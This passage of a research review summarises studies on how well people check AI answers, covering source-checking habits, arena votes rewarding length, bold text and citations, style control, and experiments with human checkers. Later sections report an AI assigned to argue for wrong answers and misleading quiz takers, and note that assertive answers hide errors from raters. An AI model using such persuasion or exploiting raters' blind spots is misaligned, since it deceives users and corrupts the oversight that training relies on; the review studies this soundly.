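Among the trained students, 39% did not succeed on any item. When the item was a dubious or surprising news story, 44% read laterally and judged it correctly, but only 14% did so when it was a message from a campaign group or an industry association, because those messages call for partial trust, which is harder than spotting a hoax.

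Students' accounts of their own habits were a poor guide to what they did. Before the course, they said they used lateral reading strategies between "sometimes" and "often", yet only 7% had solved even one item that way. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, a later study of 2,278 pupils by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, found a similar gap before teaching between preferring lateral reading and doing it. A labelling project that asks its raters whether they checked the sources should expect some of them to overstate their checking.

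Getting people to open a second page is easier than getting them to draw the right conclusion from it. In *Lateral reading*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added four one-hour modules to an online nutrition course. Average scores among the 87 students who completed the study rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. On a task about a climate website with fossil fuel funding, the number who read laterally rose from three to 67, but 31 of those 67 either decided that the site was credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may come from taking the test twice, although the students judged different websites each time.

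*Measuring what matters*, a study of one biology teacher's classes, found the same thing after five lessons. The share of responses with signs of lateral reading rose from 7% to 61%, but some students who had found out who funded a similar site counted the funding in its favour because it came from a company as large as Exxon Mobil. These students had correctly identified who was behind the site but misjudged what that meant for its credibility.

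Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, pooled 64 controlled studies of training in source evaluation. On average, trained groups scored 0.42 standard deviations higher than untrained ones, which puts a typical trained person ahead of about 66% of untrained people. Lateral reading had the largest effects of the four approaches they compared, and training on the open internet worked better than training on prepared documents. But results varied widely. They would expect a new study to find an effect anywhere between −0.33 and 1.17, so some courses may do nothing or slight harm. Brodsky and colleagues tested their college students only a few weeks after the lessons and did not know whether the gains would last.

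### How often people open the sources of an AI answer

Since these studies, much everyday searching has moved to AI-written answers, which often link to sources. Readers can check a source in one click but rarely do. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults, 58% of whom ran at least one Google search in March 2025 that produced an AI summary. When a summary appeared, people clicked on a source cited in it in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When no summary appeared, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Part of the difference between 8% and 15% may come from the questions people searched for, since Google does not choose at random which searches get a summary.

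Most of those people had no particular duty to check anything, and someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg may reasonably stop at the summary. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) also reports little checking in a user study of several chatbots. Users paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking about 12% of the time. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems such as Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

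*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports the most checking, with 83 of the 197 participants who saw citations (42%) checking at least one. This measure is generous, because each participant saw about ten answers with citations and a single check on any of them counted. Participants who checked more often trusted the answers less. Some of the citations were random, and when people checked those, they gave the answer an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Checking seems to have cancelled any trust the random citations would have added, but people may also have checked because they were already suspicious.

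Readers who pay more attention to an answer do not always notice its invalid references. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants who received references spent more time on their first task and clicked on its page more often. The researchers expected these participants to notice when some references were invalid, but found no sign that they did. Participants trusted answers with invalid links about as much as the other answers.

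### When people do use source information

Fendt and colleagues review a long line of research in which people look harder at a source when the topic matters to them and they know enough to follow it. Readers can also link conflicting claims to their sources and use this to decide whom to trust. This is mildly encouraging for debate, which presents the judge with conflicting claims by design. But it would help only if the debaters cite different documents, because the debaters themselves are two AI systems with the same motive to win.

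Ignoring the source can also be the right policy. Wineburg and McGrew cite earlier research on how scholars read in their own fields. In that research, mathematicians deliberately ignored a paper's author as a distraction, while historians speculated at length about who the author was and what he or she represented. Historians usually can't test a letter the way mathematicians can test each step of a proof.

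Naming the source also adds little when people judge news headlines. In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* (2020), Dias, Pennycook and Rand showed people headlines with or without prominent information about the publisher. The information had little effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were, because most headlines from distrusted publishers already seemed implausible. However, people lowered their rating of a plausible headline when they learned that it came from a publisher they distrusted.

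If implausible claims mostly come from bad sources, a reader can ignore the byline and do reasonably well, which is a fair objection to reading the Stanford results as proof that people believe anything with a good logo. In AI training, this approach works only as long as plausible answers tend to be true. Plausibility is a weaker guide to truth when the judge does not know the subject. Bowkis and colleagues' argument about training on approval gives a reason to expect it to become weaker still, because the errors that remain are the ones that look right to reviewers. The wrong aspirin answer is like a plausible headline from an unreliable publisher, but the plain, correct answer may well come from the same source.

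### From readers to paid raters

High-school students are a poor model for professional annotators, but youth alone can't explain the failures, because most of the historians, who were between 39 and 69 and held doctorates, also did badly. Lack of time is not a good explanation either. The fact checkers left the College's page after half a minute on average, and the one who searched Wikipedia reached a sound verdict in under two minutes. Annotators on the *Cheems* project had about twelve minutes for each set of three answers, which is enough time for a search like that but not for a careful reading of every cited paper.

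Readers often don't check other sites even when they are told they can. Wineburg and McGrew reminded participants at the start of each task that they could open new tabs or go to other websites, but nine of the 25 students never left the College's site. Brodsky and colleagues cite earlier research in which adults rarely searched even after being told that they could. So although Wang and colleagues removed an obstacle by encouraging their annotators to search the web, encouragement alone may not have led to much checking. Researchers have separately tested, on AI outputs, which instructions or tools get raters to check.

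Differences in pay make these findings harder to apply to raters. The Stanford undergraduates got a $25 gift card whatever they concluded, and the students on the nutrition course earned points for finishing the modules, not for the quality of their work. Fact checkers can lose their jobs over errors. Fendt and colleagues report that few people make the effort to check a source unless motivated, so raters who earn more for being right might check more than these students did. Raters who earn a fixed sum per comparison have a reason to check less, since each page they open lowers their hourly wage. The Stanford studies did not vary pay, so they cannot show how large either effect would be.

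Raters probably resemble online readers most in facing unfamiliar subjects, because a rater may get a question about chickenpox, then one about tax law, then one about Roman roads. In a 2023 opinion piece for Education Week, a member of the Stanford team writes that award-winning academics are also fooled when they judge sites outside their expertise. The piece describes the website of the International Life Sciences Institute, a group backed by the food industry. Even close readers of the site would not learn that the confectionery company Mars had left the group because it did not want to be involved in "advocacy-led studies". Hiring experts therefore helps mainly when a project sends each expert questions from their own field.

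Lateral reading only partly carries over to AI answers. Fact checkers start by asking who is behind the information, but for an AI answer the reply is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. They also ask what other sources say, and this works as well on a chatbot as on a website. A search for aspirin and chickenpox, for example, would turn up Reye's syndrome within seconds. But the six cited papers are real, and looking up their journals and authors might only make them seem more trustworthy. Wineburg and McGrew's fact checkers did well partly because they read so little of what was in front of them, whereas here someone has to read the papers to find the patients' ages.

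## What votes on AI answers reveal about citations, length and style

An arena is a public website where anyone can ask two unnamed AI models a question, read their answers side by side and vote for the better one. Arenas have collected hundreds of thousands of votes. Each vote has the same form as a preference label, but the voter chose the question and knows what they wanted from the answer. They often don't know whether the answer is right.

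### Crowd votes on answers with web citations

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena for models that search the web and cite what they find. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, the researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Users could click any citation to open its source.

Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a plain fact. The rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or creative writing, so most votes can't be checked against a correct answer. To check that people weren't voting at random, three experts judged 100 of the comparisons again. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some disagreement is natural, since only the person who typed a question knows what it was for.

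Miroyan and colleagues then added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model, which turns scores into predicted preferences. A feature's coefficient measures how much an answer's chances improve when it leads its rival on that feature by one standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between two answers. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. If two answers would otherwise split the vote evenly, a lead of one standard deviation raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 58% for length, or about 55% for citations.

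These coefficients resemble the weight on polish in the two-weight model, but they were estimated without controlling for correctness. If longer answers tend to be more complete, the length coefficient includes the value of completeness. On factual lookups, where extra length adds less, the length coefficient fell to 0.156, or about a 54% chance of winning the vote.

Counting citations does not reveal whether they support anything. To find out whether support mattered to voters, Miroyan and colleagues took a smaller sample and worked through it as follows:

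1. They drew about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request, or roughly 800 in total.
2. They downloaded the cited pages, more than 20,000 documents.
3. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into claims and paired each claim with the page cited for it.
4. The same model compared the claim with the page and labelled the citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting.
5. They counted the labels in each answer and added the counts to the voting model.

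Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so either would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even vote to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Among the irrelevant citations, the researchers found models citing loosely related pages, inventing connections, or making claims that went slightly beyond the source.

Voters may be rewarding citations without checking them, or they may prefer long, thorough answers, which have room for more citations of every sort. That preference could produce both positive coefficients even if nobody looked at the references. In that case, voters still did not mark irrelevant citations down enough to cancel the benefit of a longer answer. The result for contradicting citations is weaker evidence, because the analysis could easily have missed a real penalty if such citations were rare in the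 sample. In addition, an AI model produced the labels, and human experts checked only some of them.

Voters responded to more than the citations. In a side experiment, Miroyan and colleagues entered one model in the ordinary chat arena with and without web search, and hid its citations. Over 544 comparisons, voters did not significantly prefer either version overall, but on factual lookups they preferred the one that had searched. The researchers attribute this to the precise dates, names and figures that search supplies. Such details are usually a good sign, but a model can also invent them.

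Votes were a poor guide to accuracy on simple facts. Ten models answered between 89% and 93% of a set of short factual questions correctly, but their win rates in Search Arena ranged from 29% to 67%. The model with the lowest win rate answered 91% correctly. Most arena questions are harder or more open than these, so voters may have had good reasons for their choices, but accuracy on simple facts can't have been the main one.

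The same votes offer some evidence on whether people consider who is behind a source. Answers that cited technology sites, community platforms or social media did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. The Wikipedia result may not reflect distrust, since its articles are often too broad for a specific question or too old for one about this week's news. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, looked at 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited a news outlet. Answer length predicted the vote, but the outlets' quality ratings and political leanings did not. However, about 90% to 96% of each provider's rated news citations went to high-quality outlets, so voters had few chances to penalize low-quality ones.

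People can still have firm views on where a citation belongs. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which one needed a citation more. They chose the medical sentence over those from each of the seven other categories between 57% and 76% of the time. Readers want a reference for a claim like an aspirin dose, so a useless reference there is more likely to reassure them.

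### Votes by researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arena for questions about scientific literature and reports a different pattern. For the first phase, the team recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and trained them for an hour. The arena has collected more than 20,000 votes. In each comparison, both models answer using the same 30 passages from scientific papers. Software then strips bold text, bullet points and other formatting from the answers.

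The AI model o4-mini labelled every citation in a sample of 3,000 votes. The table shows the coefficients alongside those from Search Arena. Each percentage is the chance that an answer wins if it leads by one standard deviation on that measure and the two answers are otherwise evenly matched.

| Feature | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |
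| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), counted together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | no significant effect | counted with irrelevant ones |

Researchers favoured answers whose citations supported their claims and marked down answers with irrelevant or contradicting citations. Zhao and colleagues merged those last two kinds into one class, so the penalty may come mostly from the contradictions. Researchers, too, may be fairly indifferent to irrelevant citations.

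The pattern also doesn't prove that the voters opened the papers. A model that misreports its sources will often write something false, and a specialist can recognise a false statement about their own field without looking at the reference. The votes would then follow citation support even though nobody had checked it. This might be good enough for training, as long as each question goes to someone who knows the subject.

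### Fewer citations from more varied sources

Features of an answer tend to occur together, so the results of an analysis can depend on which of them it takes into account. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes with a more careful statistical model. It also analysed 169 comparisons that 31 PhD annotators had judged from ResearchQA, another collection of answers to research questions. Judges in both datasets could open the cited sources.

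The analysis uses a mixed-effects model, which estimates the influence of each feature while allowing for differences between groups. For the SciArena votes, the groupings include the AI model that wrote the answer and the type of question. Without this step, if a popular model cited very little, its popularity could look like a dislike of citations.

Hou and colleagues measured the variety of an answer's sources separately from the number of its citations. For variety they used Shannon entropy:

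variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper eight times scores 0, and an answer that cites eight papers once each scores 3.

In the SciArena votes, an answer that led its rival by one standard deviation in variety was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, an effect that was only just statistically significant. The same lead in number of citations made an answer 3.5 points less likely to win. In ResearchQA, the lead in variety raised the chance of winning by 11.7 points and the lead in citations lowered it by 6.5, though with so few comparisons the drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to 13 points.

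The analysis varies the number of citations while holding their variety constant, so an answer can gain citations mainly by citing the same sources again. Perhaps researchers dislike this repetition rather than references in general.

The ResearchQA annotators also penalised mismatched reference lists, in which a numbered citation has no entry at the end or an entry has no citation in the text. An answer with one standard deviation more mismatches than its competitor lost 10.1 points. Some annotators evidently looked at the references, or at least noticed that something was missing. But a reader can find mismatches without opening a source, and a list without any would pass this check even if none of the papers supported the answer's claims.

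Length had the largest effect on ResearchQA, at 21.4 points, but no significant effect on the SciArena votes. All 169 comparisons were between the same two models, so if annotators preferred the wordier model for some other reason, that would appear in the analysis as a preference for length.

### AI judges with no access to the sources

Developers often use an AI judge for comparisons like these. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four AI judges, which saw the text and the references but could not open the sources. For the SciArena pairs, the table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when it leads by one standard deviation. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

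| Feature | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | (+1.4) | (−0.4) | −12.8 |
| Length | (−1.2) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | (0.0) |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

Three of the four AI judges tended to prefer longer answers, but the researchers did not. The exception, Skywork, is the only one trained specifically to judge, and it penalised numerous citations much more heavily than the researchers did. A developer who replaced the researchers with any of these models would get labels that lean differently from theirs, in ways that depend on the model. On ResearchQA, the human annotators significantly penalised mismatched reference lists, but none of the four models did.

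Hou and colleagues then tested the AI judges by damaging the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. They left the text alone, so any change in the verdict must come from the references. Giving the papers future publication dates, giving them wrong past dates, or scrambling the words of their titles all made the judges less likely to prefer the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Every judge reacted more to the wrong past dates than to the future ones, even though a future date is much more obviously fake.

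The judges reacted least when the links were shuffled so that each title led to the wrong paper. Answers lost only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the judges. Of the four faults, this one would have been the most serious for a person trying to check a claim.

The problem persisted with better models in Zhao and colleagues' own test of AI judges on 2,000 SciArena votes. The best judge, o3, chose the same answer as the researcher 65.1% of the time, and the weakest 57.5%. A second researcher from a similar field agreed with the first on 82% of a separate sample of 400 votes. The AI judges in both papers date from 2024 and 2025, and today's models may do better, particularly if they can open the sources.

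### Why the public and researchers may differ

Expertise may explain the difference between Search Arena and SciArena. Specialists know more about what a paper is likely to contain, and they can easily use that knowledge in SciArena because its citations give an author and year. Someone who works on the topic may recognise "Huang et al. 2023" and know that the paper is about something else. A member of the public who sees a numbered link to an unfamiliar website has much less information for judging the citation.

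But the tasks in the two arenas also differ. SciArena's models write from the same 30 passages, so an extra citation is weak evidence that a model searched harder. In Search Arena each model does its own searching, and more citations can be a sign that it found more. One model there won 63.9% of its contests when set to retrieve more from the web and 57.6% on its normal setting. Voters who liked its broader coverage would also have been choosing answers with more citations, some of them irrelevant.

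SciArena also removed formatting that Search Arena left in. Access to sources is a less likely explanation, because voters in both arenas could open them. Researchers may have understood the sources they opened more easily, or opened more of them, but none of the analyses uses data on who clicked.

Search Arena and SciArena also labeled citations slightly differently. In Search Arena, Gemini compared a cited page with the single claim attached to it, while in SciArena, o4-mini compared a cited paper with what the whole answer said about that paper. The same citation might therefore count as irrelevant under one procedure and supporting under the other.

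The measured effect of citations on votes may depend on what else an analysis controls for. Zhao and colleagues found that researchers voting in one arena slightly preferred answers with more citations, while Hou and colleagues found a clear preference for fewer in votes from the same arena. Neither paper establishes why the results differ, but one possible reason is that Hou and colleagues also controlled for the variety of sources and the content of the answers. Similar controls might shrink or reverse the Search Arena coefficient for irrelevant citations. When Yang looked only at comparisons in which both answers cited news, the number of citations no longer predicted the vote, although that sample was also much smaller.

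All three analyses of human votes are correlational. Nobody changed a citation to see whether people's votes changed. Testing whether expertise makes the difference would require showing researchers and members of the public the same answers in the same interface.

### Length, formatting and tone

Voters favour longer answers in most arenas. Zhao and colleagues list length coefficients of 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, the best-known general arena, and 0.27 for an arena where people ask about images. Both are well above SciArena's 0.141.

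The most detailed recent evidence on formatting comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes on answers in French. They measured only what the model had written by the time the user voted.

In a model with other formatting features, having one standard deviation more bold text than the competing answer raised an answer's odds of winning by 19%. Adding length, vocabulary and sentence structure to the model reduced this to 11%, enough to turn an even contest into one of about 53 to 47. Length raised the odds by 8%. Lists made no significant difference once the other features were in the model. Longer answers usually contain more bold text and more lists, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributes.

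A more varied vocabulary raised an answer's odds of winning a vote by 17%, more than bold text did. Voters can see bold text at a glance but have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary, which suggests that many of them read the answers. They may be responding to the precise terms that a specific answer needs rather than to variety itself.

Bold text mattered less after a longer exchange. In the full model, it raised the odds by 16% when people voted after a single question and by 3% when they had asked at least one more. The figures for vocabulary were 16% and 14%. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have worked with an answer for a while. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or already be more careful readers.

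In a separate analysis of formatting by topic, bold text was associated with winning in every subject. The figure was 36% for health and 22% for all topics together, although estimates for single subjects are rough. There is no sign here that people set appearance aside when the question was about health.

These features have little influence on any one vote, which depends mostly on other things. A model given only who wrote each answer and how it was formatted predicted 63.5% of the votes it had been fitted to, and adding length and all the language features raised this to 64.2%. A small preference can still matter in training if most voters share it.

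Research on these votes has paid less attention to confident tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the analysis of Chatbot Arena to emoji count and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. LMArena cautions that a positive tone may just accompany better answers. Sentiment is also a poor proxy for confidence, since a cheerful answer can be hesitant. None of these analyses measures confidence directly, so they cannot show whether voters reward it.

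### How leaderboards adjust for style

Arenas use their votes to rank models, and developers advertise the results, so a model that wins through formatting gains a real advantage. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced a correction called style control in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. It adds the style differences between two answers to the statistical model of the votes and estimates their effect together with the AI models' ratings. Each AI model's adjusted rating then estimates how often it would win if the two answers did not differ in style.

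Suppose one model beats another 60% of the time and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. Adjusting for length with Search Arena's coefficient lowers its win rate to about 52%.

According to *RSI Arena* (2026), a paper that borrows the method, Arena's version of style control adjusts for length, headers, list items and bold text, and has been the default view of its leaderboard since May 2025. Compar:IA also applies style control by default, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a version for another leaderboard. Arena's version does not adjust for the number of citations. Arena has a separate leaderboard for answers based on web searches, because they differ in style from ordinary chat. When Miroyan and colleagues adjusted for length, number of citations and type of source at once, the search models' ratings moved closer together.

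The correction can rearrange a leaderboard. On Compar:IA's site in July 2026, applying it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. In Zilinskas and colleagues' analysis, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more.

It is less clear that the adjusted ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven measures of capability that do not depend on votes. The broadest measure covered 38 of the models. Its correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 with the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 with the fully adjusted one. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven measures, but chance could explain each drop.

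Controlling for style did not bring the ranking closer to capability, as it should have if formatting merely distracted voters. Stronger models may instead organise their answers more clearly, and voters may be right to like that. In that case, style control removes part of what makes an answer good. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the rankings with and without style control side by side. They write that separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changes how an answer looks but keeps its content the same.

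## Experiments with people checking a single AI answer

Unlike most arena votes, controlled experiments can measure how often people judge correctly. In the simplest designs, people see one AI system's answer, and no opponent criticises it.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In an early experiment for *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues gave people hard multiple-choice questions and let them chat with an AI model before answering. The result looked encouraging because people with the model did better than either people or the model alone. The researchers thought cross-examining the model had helped.

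Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On questions of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. They did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

Hard questions probably prompt longer conversations, so this doesn't mean that asking more did harm. But it fits a simple strategy of answering the questions you know and taking the model's word on the rest. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and can only guess at the rest. Alone, the person scores 65%. If they copy the model whenever they don't know, they score 82.5%, which is better than either the person or the model alone, without evaluating any of the model's answers.

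This works only while the model is usually right and the person can correctly answer some questions the model gets wrong. If the model improves to 99% accuracy and the person is right on 95% of the questions they feel sure of, the pair scores 97.8%, less than the model alone. If instead the model misleads the person on everything they don't know, the pair scores 30%, which is worse than guessing.

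The strategy can't fully explain why people with the model beat the model alone. Bowman and colleagues also asked about long stories that nobody had time to read in full, so people had little knowledge of their own to use. People with the model still beat the model alone, and the number of messages made no difference.

### Questioning the model without other sources

Recchia and colleagues then picked questions to which most people could contribute very little, drawn from contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four questions unaided, chatted with GPT-3.5 about them, and answered again. They were not allowed to search the web. The model had got exactly one of each person's four questions wrong when the researchers tested it beforehand. Half of the participants also read two short arguments by the model, one for each possible answer.

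People working unaided were right 55% of the time. After the chat they were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they had also read the arguments for both sides. The model alone scored 75%. Of the two chat groups, only the one that had not read the arguments scored significantly below the model, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, reports that people ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, or 38%. Given their overall accuracy, they must have been right about 82% of the time when the model was right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the right answer during the chat. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from what it told them, or both. People who had read arguments for both sides did better on the questions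 the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

Some people found errors by questioning the model. Recchia and colleagues doubt this would work on a model that is wrong but consistent, because its answers would not contradict each other.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

In the main experiment, people could look things up. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. The subjects were contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. Each question went like this:

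1. The participant read the question and its two possible answers, and set a slider to show how likely each one seemed.
2. They read an answer by GPT-4, with its reasoning. The researchers had told them that these answers were right most of the time but not always. In fact, 36 of the 48 were right.
3. They set the slider again.
4. They searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools.
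5. They set the slider a last time.

Half of the participants also got six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. The researchers separately recruited ten more people, who had only the web.

| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | – |
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and suggested questions, then research | 73% | 6 points |
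| Research only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

A participant who did no research and copied GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. The average participant did research and scored no higher, so they must have rejected at least as many of GPT-4's right answers as they corrected wrong ones.

Of the ten people who never saw an AI answer, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 others, and two scored 50% and 58%. The scores of those who saw GPT-4's answers clustered around GPT-4's own score, as they would if people mostly adopted its answers. In that case, their mistakes would tend to fall on the same questions, and the AI answers would have caused a systematic error. However, the group that saw no AI answers was small, and the researchers did not form it at random.

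Research made people more accurate in one sense, because it roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct answer. But most of GPT-4's answers were correct, and people grew more confident during the research in both its correct and its wrong answers. Their confidence rose less for the wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

### Why checking made people surer of wrong answers

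Someone who looks for a mistake and doesn't find one has some reason to be more confident. Suppose an AI system is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes 40% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A perfectly rational checker who found nothing would go from 75% confident to 83%. But when the search exposed an error, their confidence would drop to zero, so their average confidence in wrong answers would fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that people were treating things as evidence for the answer when they weren't.

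The Lojban questions show how that can happen. One asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed in a single word. GPT-4 suggested looking up that word, but also checking whether the opening phrase really meant "At the funeral, I". Both options began with that phrase, so confirming it doesn't help a judge choose between them, yet it can feel like evidence in the AI's favour. A wrong legal answer can likewise include a correct definition of hearsay and a correct list of exceptions, but apply the wrong exception. A reader who checks the definition and the list will find both correct.

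For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, or 55% of those it had marked as high priority. Participants without suggestions could also look up anything the AI's answer mentioned. In the first wave of the study, anyone who finished early was told to spend the remaining time verifying specific claims in the answer.

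In their written summaries, people often treated a lack of contradicting evidence as confirmation. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Recchia and colleagues see this as *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs.

Another participant, who had not understood a legal question, wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". That is closer to plain deference, which is sensible when the system is right three times in four. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because nobody did the research first and then saw the AI's answer. On some of these 12 questions, the pages that were easiest to find may also have supported the wrong answer.

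Paying participants for correct answers did not clearly help. The last 39 participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose during research. Accuracy in the group without suggested questions was 74% both before and after the bonus was introduced. Among the first 67 participants, those with suggested questions were slightly less accurate than those without, at 72% against 74%, and this gap disappeared among the last 39. The researchers changed the instructions when they introduced the bonus, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

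These freelancers did much of what the Stanford undergraduates had failed to do. They knew that the answer came from a fallible AI system, and they left it to spend 20 minutes with other sources. But they seem to have known too little law or surgery to follow the reasoning and recognise the faulty step, a problem that lateral reading does little to fix.

Recchia and colleagues are cautious about generalizing their results. They tested two simple kinds of help on questions that were hard for non-experts, and they expect that experts might do better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also far behind current models. Better models make fewer mistakes, so deferring to them does less harm on average, but a judge who defers will be no better at catching the mistakes that remain.

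### Confident answers and hurried raters

Raters who produce training data usually get far less than 20 minutes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark the errors in AI answers. The researchers varied the tone of the answers by giving the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. They then carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate how many contained factual errors.

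| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | The researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the true error rate rose but the rate crowdworkers reported fell. Crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did when the answers were cautious, and about a tenth as many when they were assertive.

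Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The crowdworkers were paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read both answers and check each for several kinds of error, which left little time to look anything up.

The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each of five styles. The instructions also tended to make cautious answers shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, so wording alone may not explain the whole difference. Still, a separate group of workers rated the answers for assertiveness, and their ratings correlated closely with the quality scores (0.68). Training on such scores could favour assertive answers whether or not they were true.

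### Advisers who argue for the wrong answer

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an adviser tries to mislead people, which GPT-4 was not doing with the freelancers. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone. The others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money for persuading them. The adviser had to argue for the wrong answer on a random half of the questions. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful, but they could not search the web.

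| Adviser | Accuracy when the adviser argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone scored 70.2%. Claude raised accuracy by about 12 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by about 15 when it didn't. Half of its advice was honest, and people did slightly worse on average with it than alone. On these figures, an adviser like Claude would have to argue for the right answer at least 55% of the time to be worth consulting. If it did so 75% of the time, people would score about 76%. The real threshold might differ, since people might trust an adviser more or less if its record changed.

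When Claude argued for the wrong answer, the quiz takers went along with it 46% of the time, but that rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question. The rate did not fall significantly when Claude argued for the right answer. People who had once stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards, 61% of the time compared with 73%. In a follow-up study, the model DeepSeek v3 misled people about as much as Claude had, and people also became warier of it as the quiz went on.

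Liu and colleagues examined whether wording could explain Claude's advantage over the human advisers. Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and advisers who used such words more often were more successful. This accounted for only a small part of Claude's advantage, and the researchers warn that such words may only accompany something else that persuades people.

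### Persuasion by volume

Much larger experiments on political opinion point to a different cue. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

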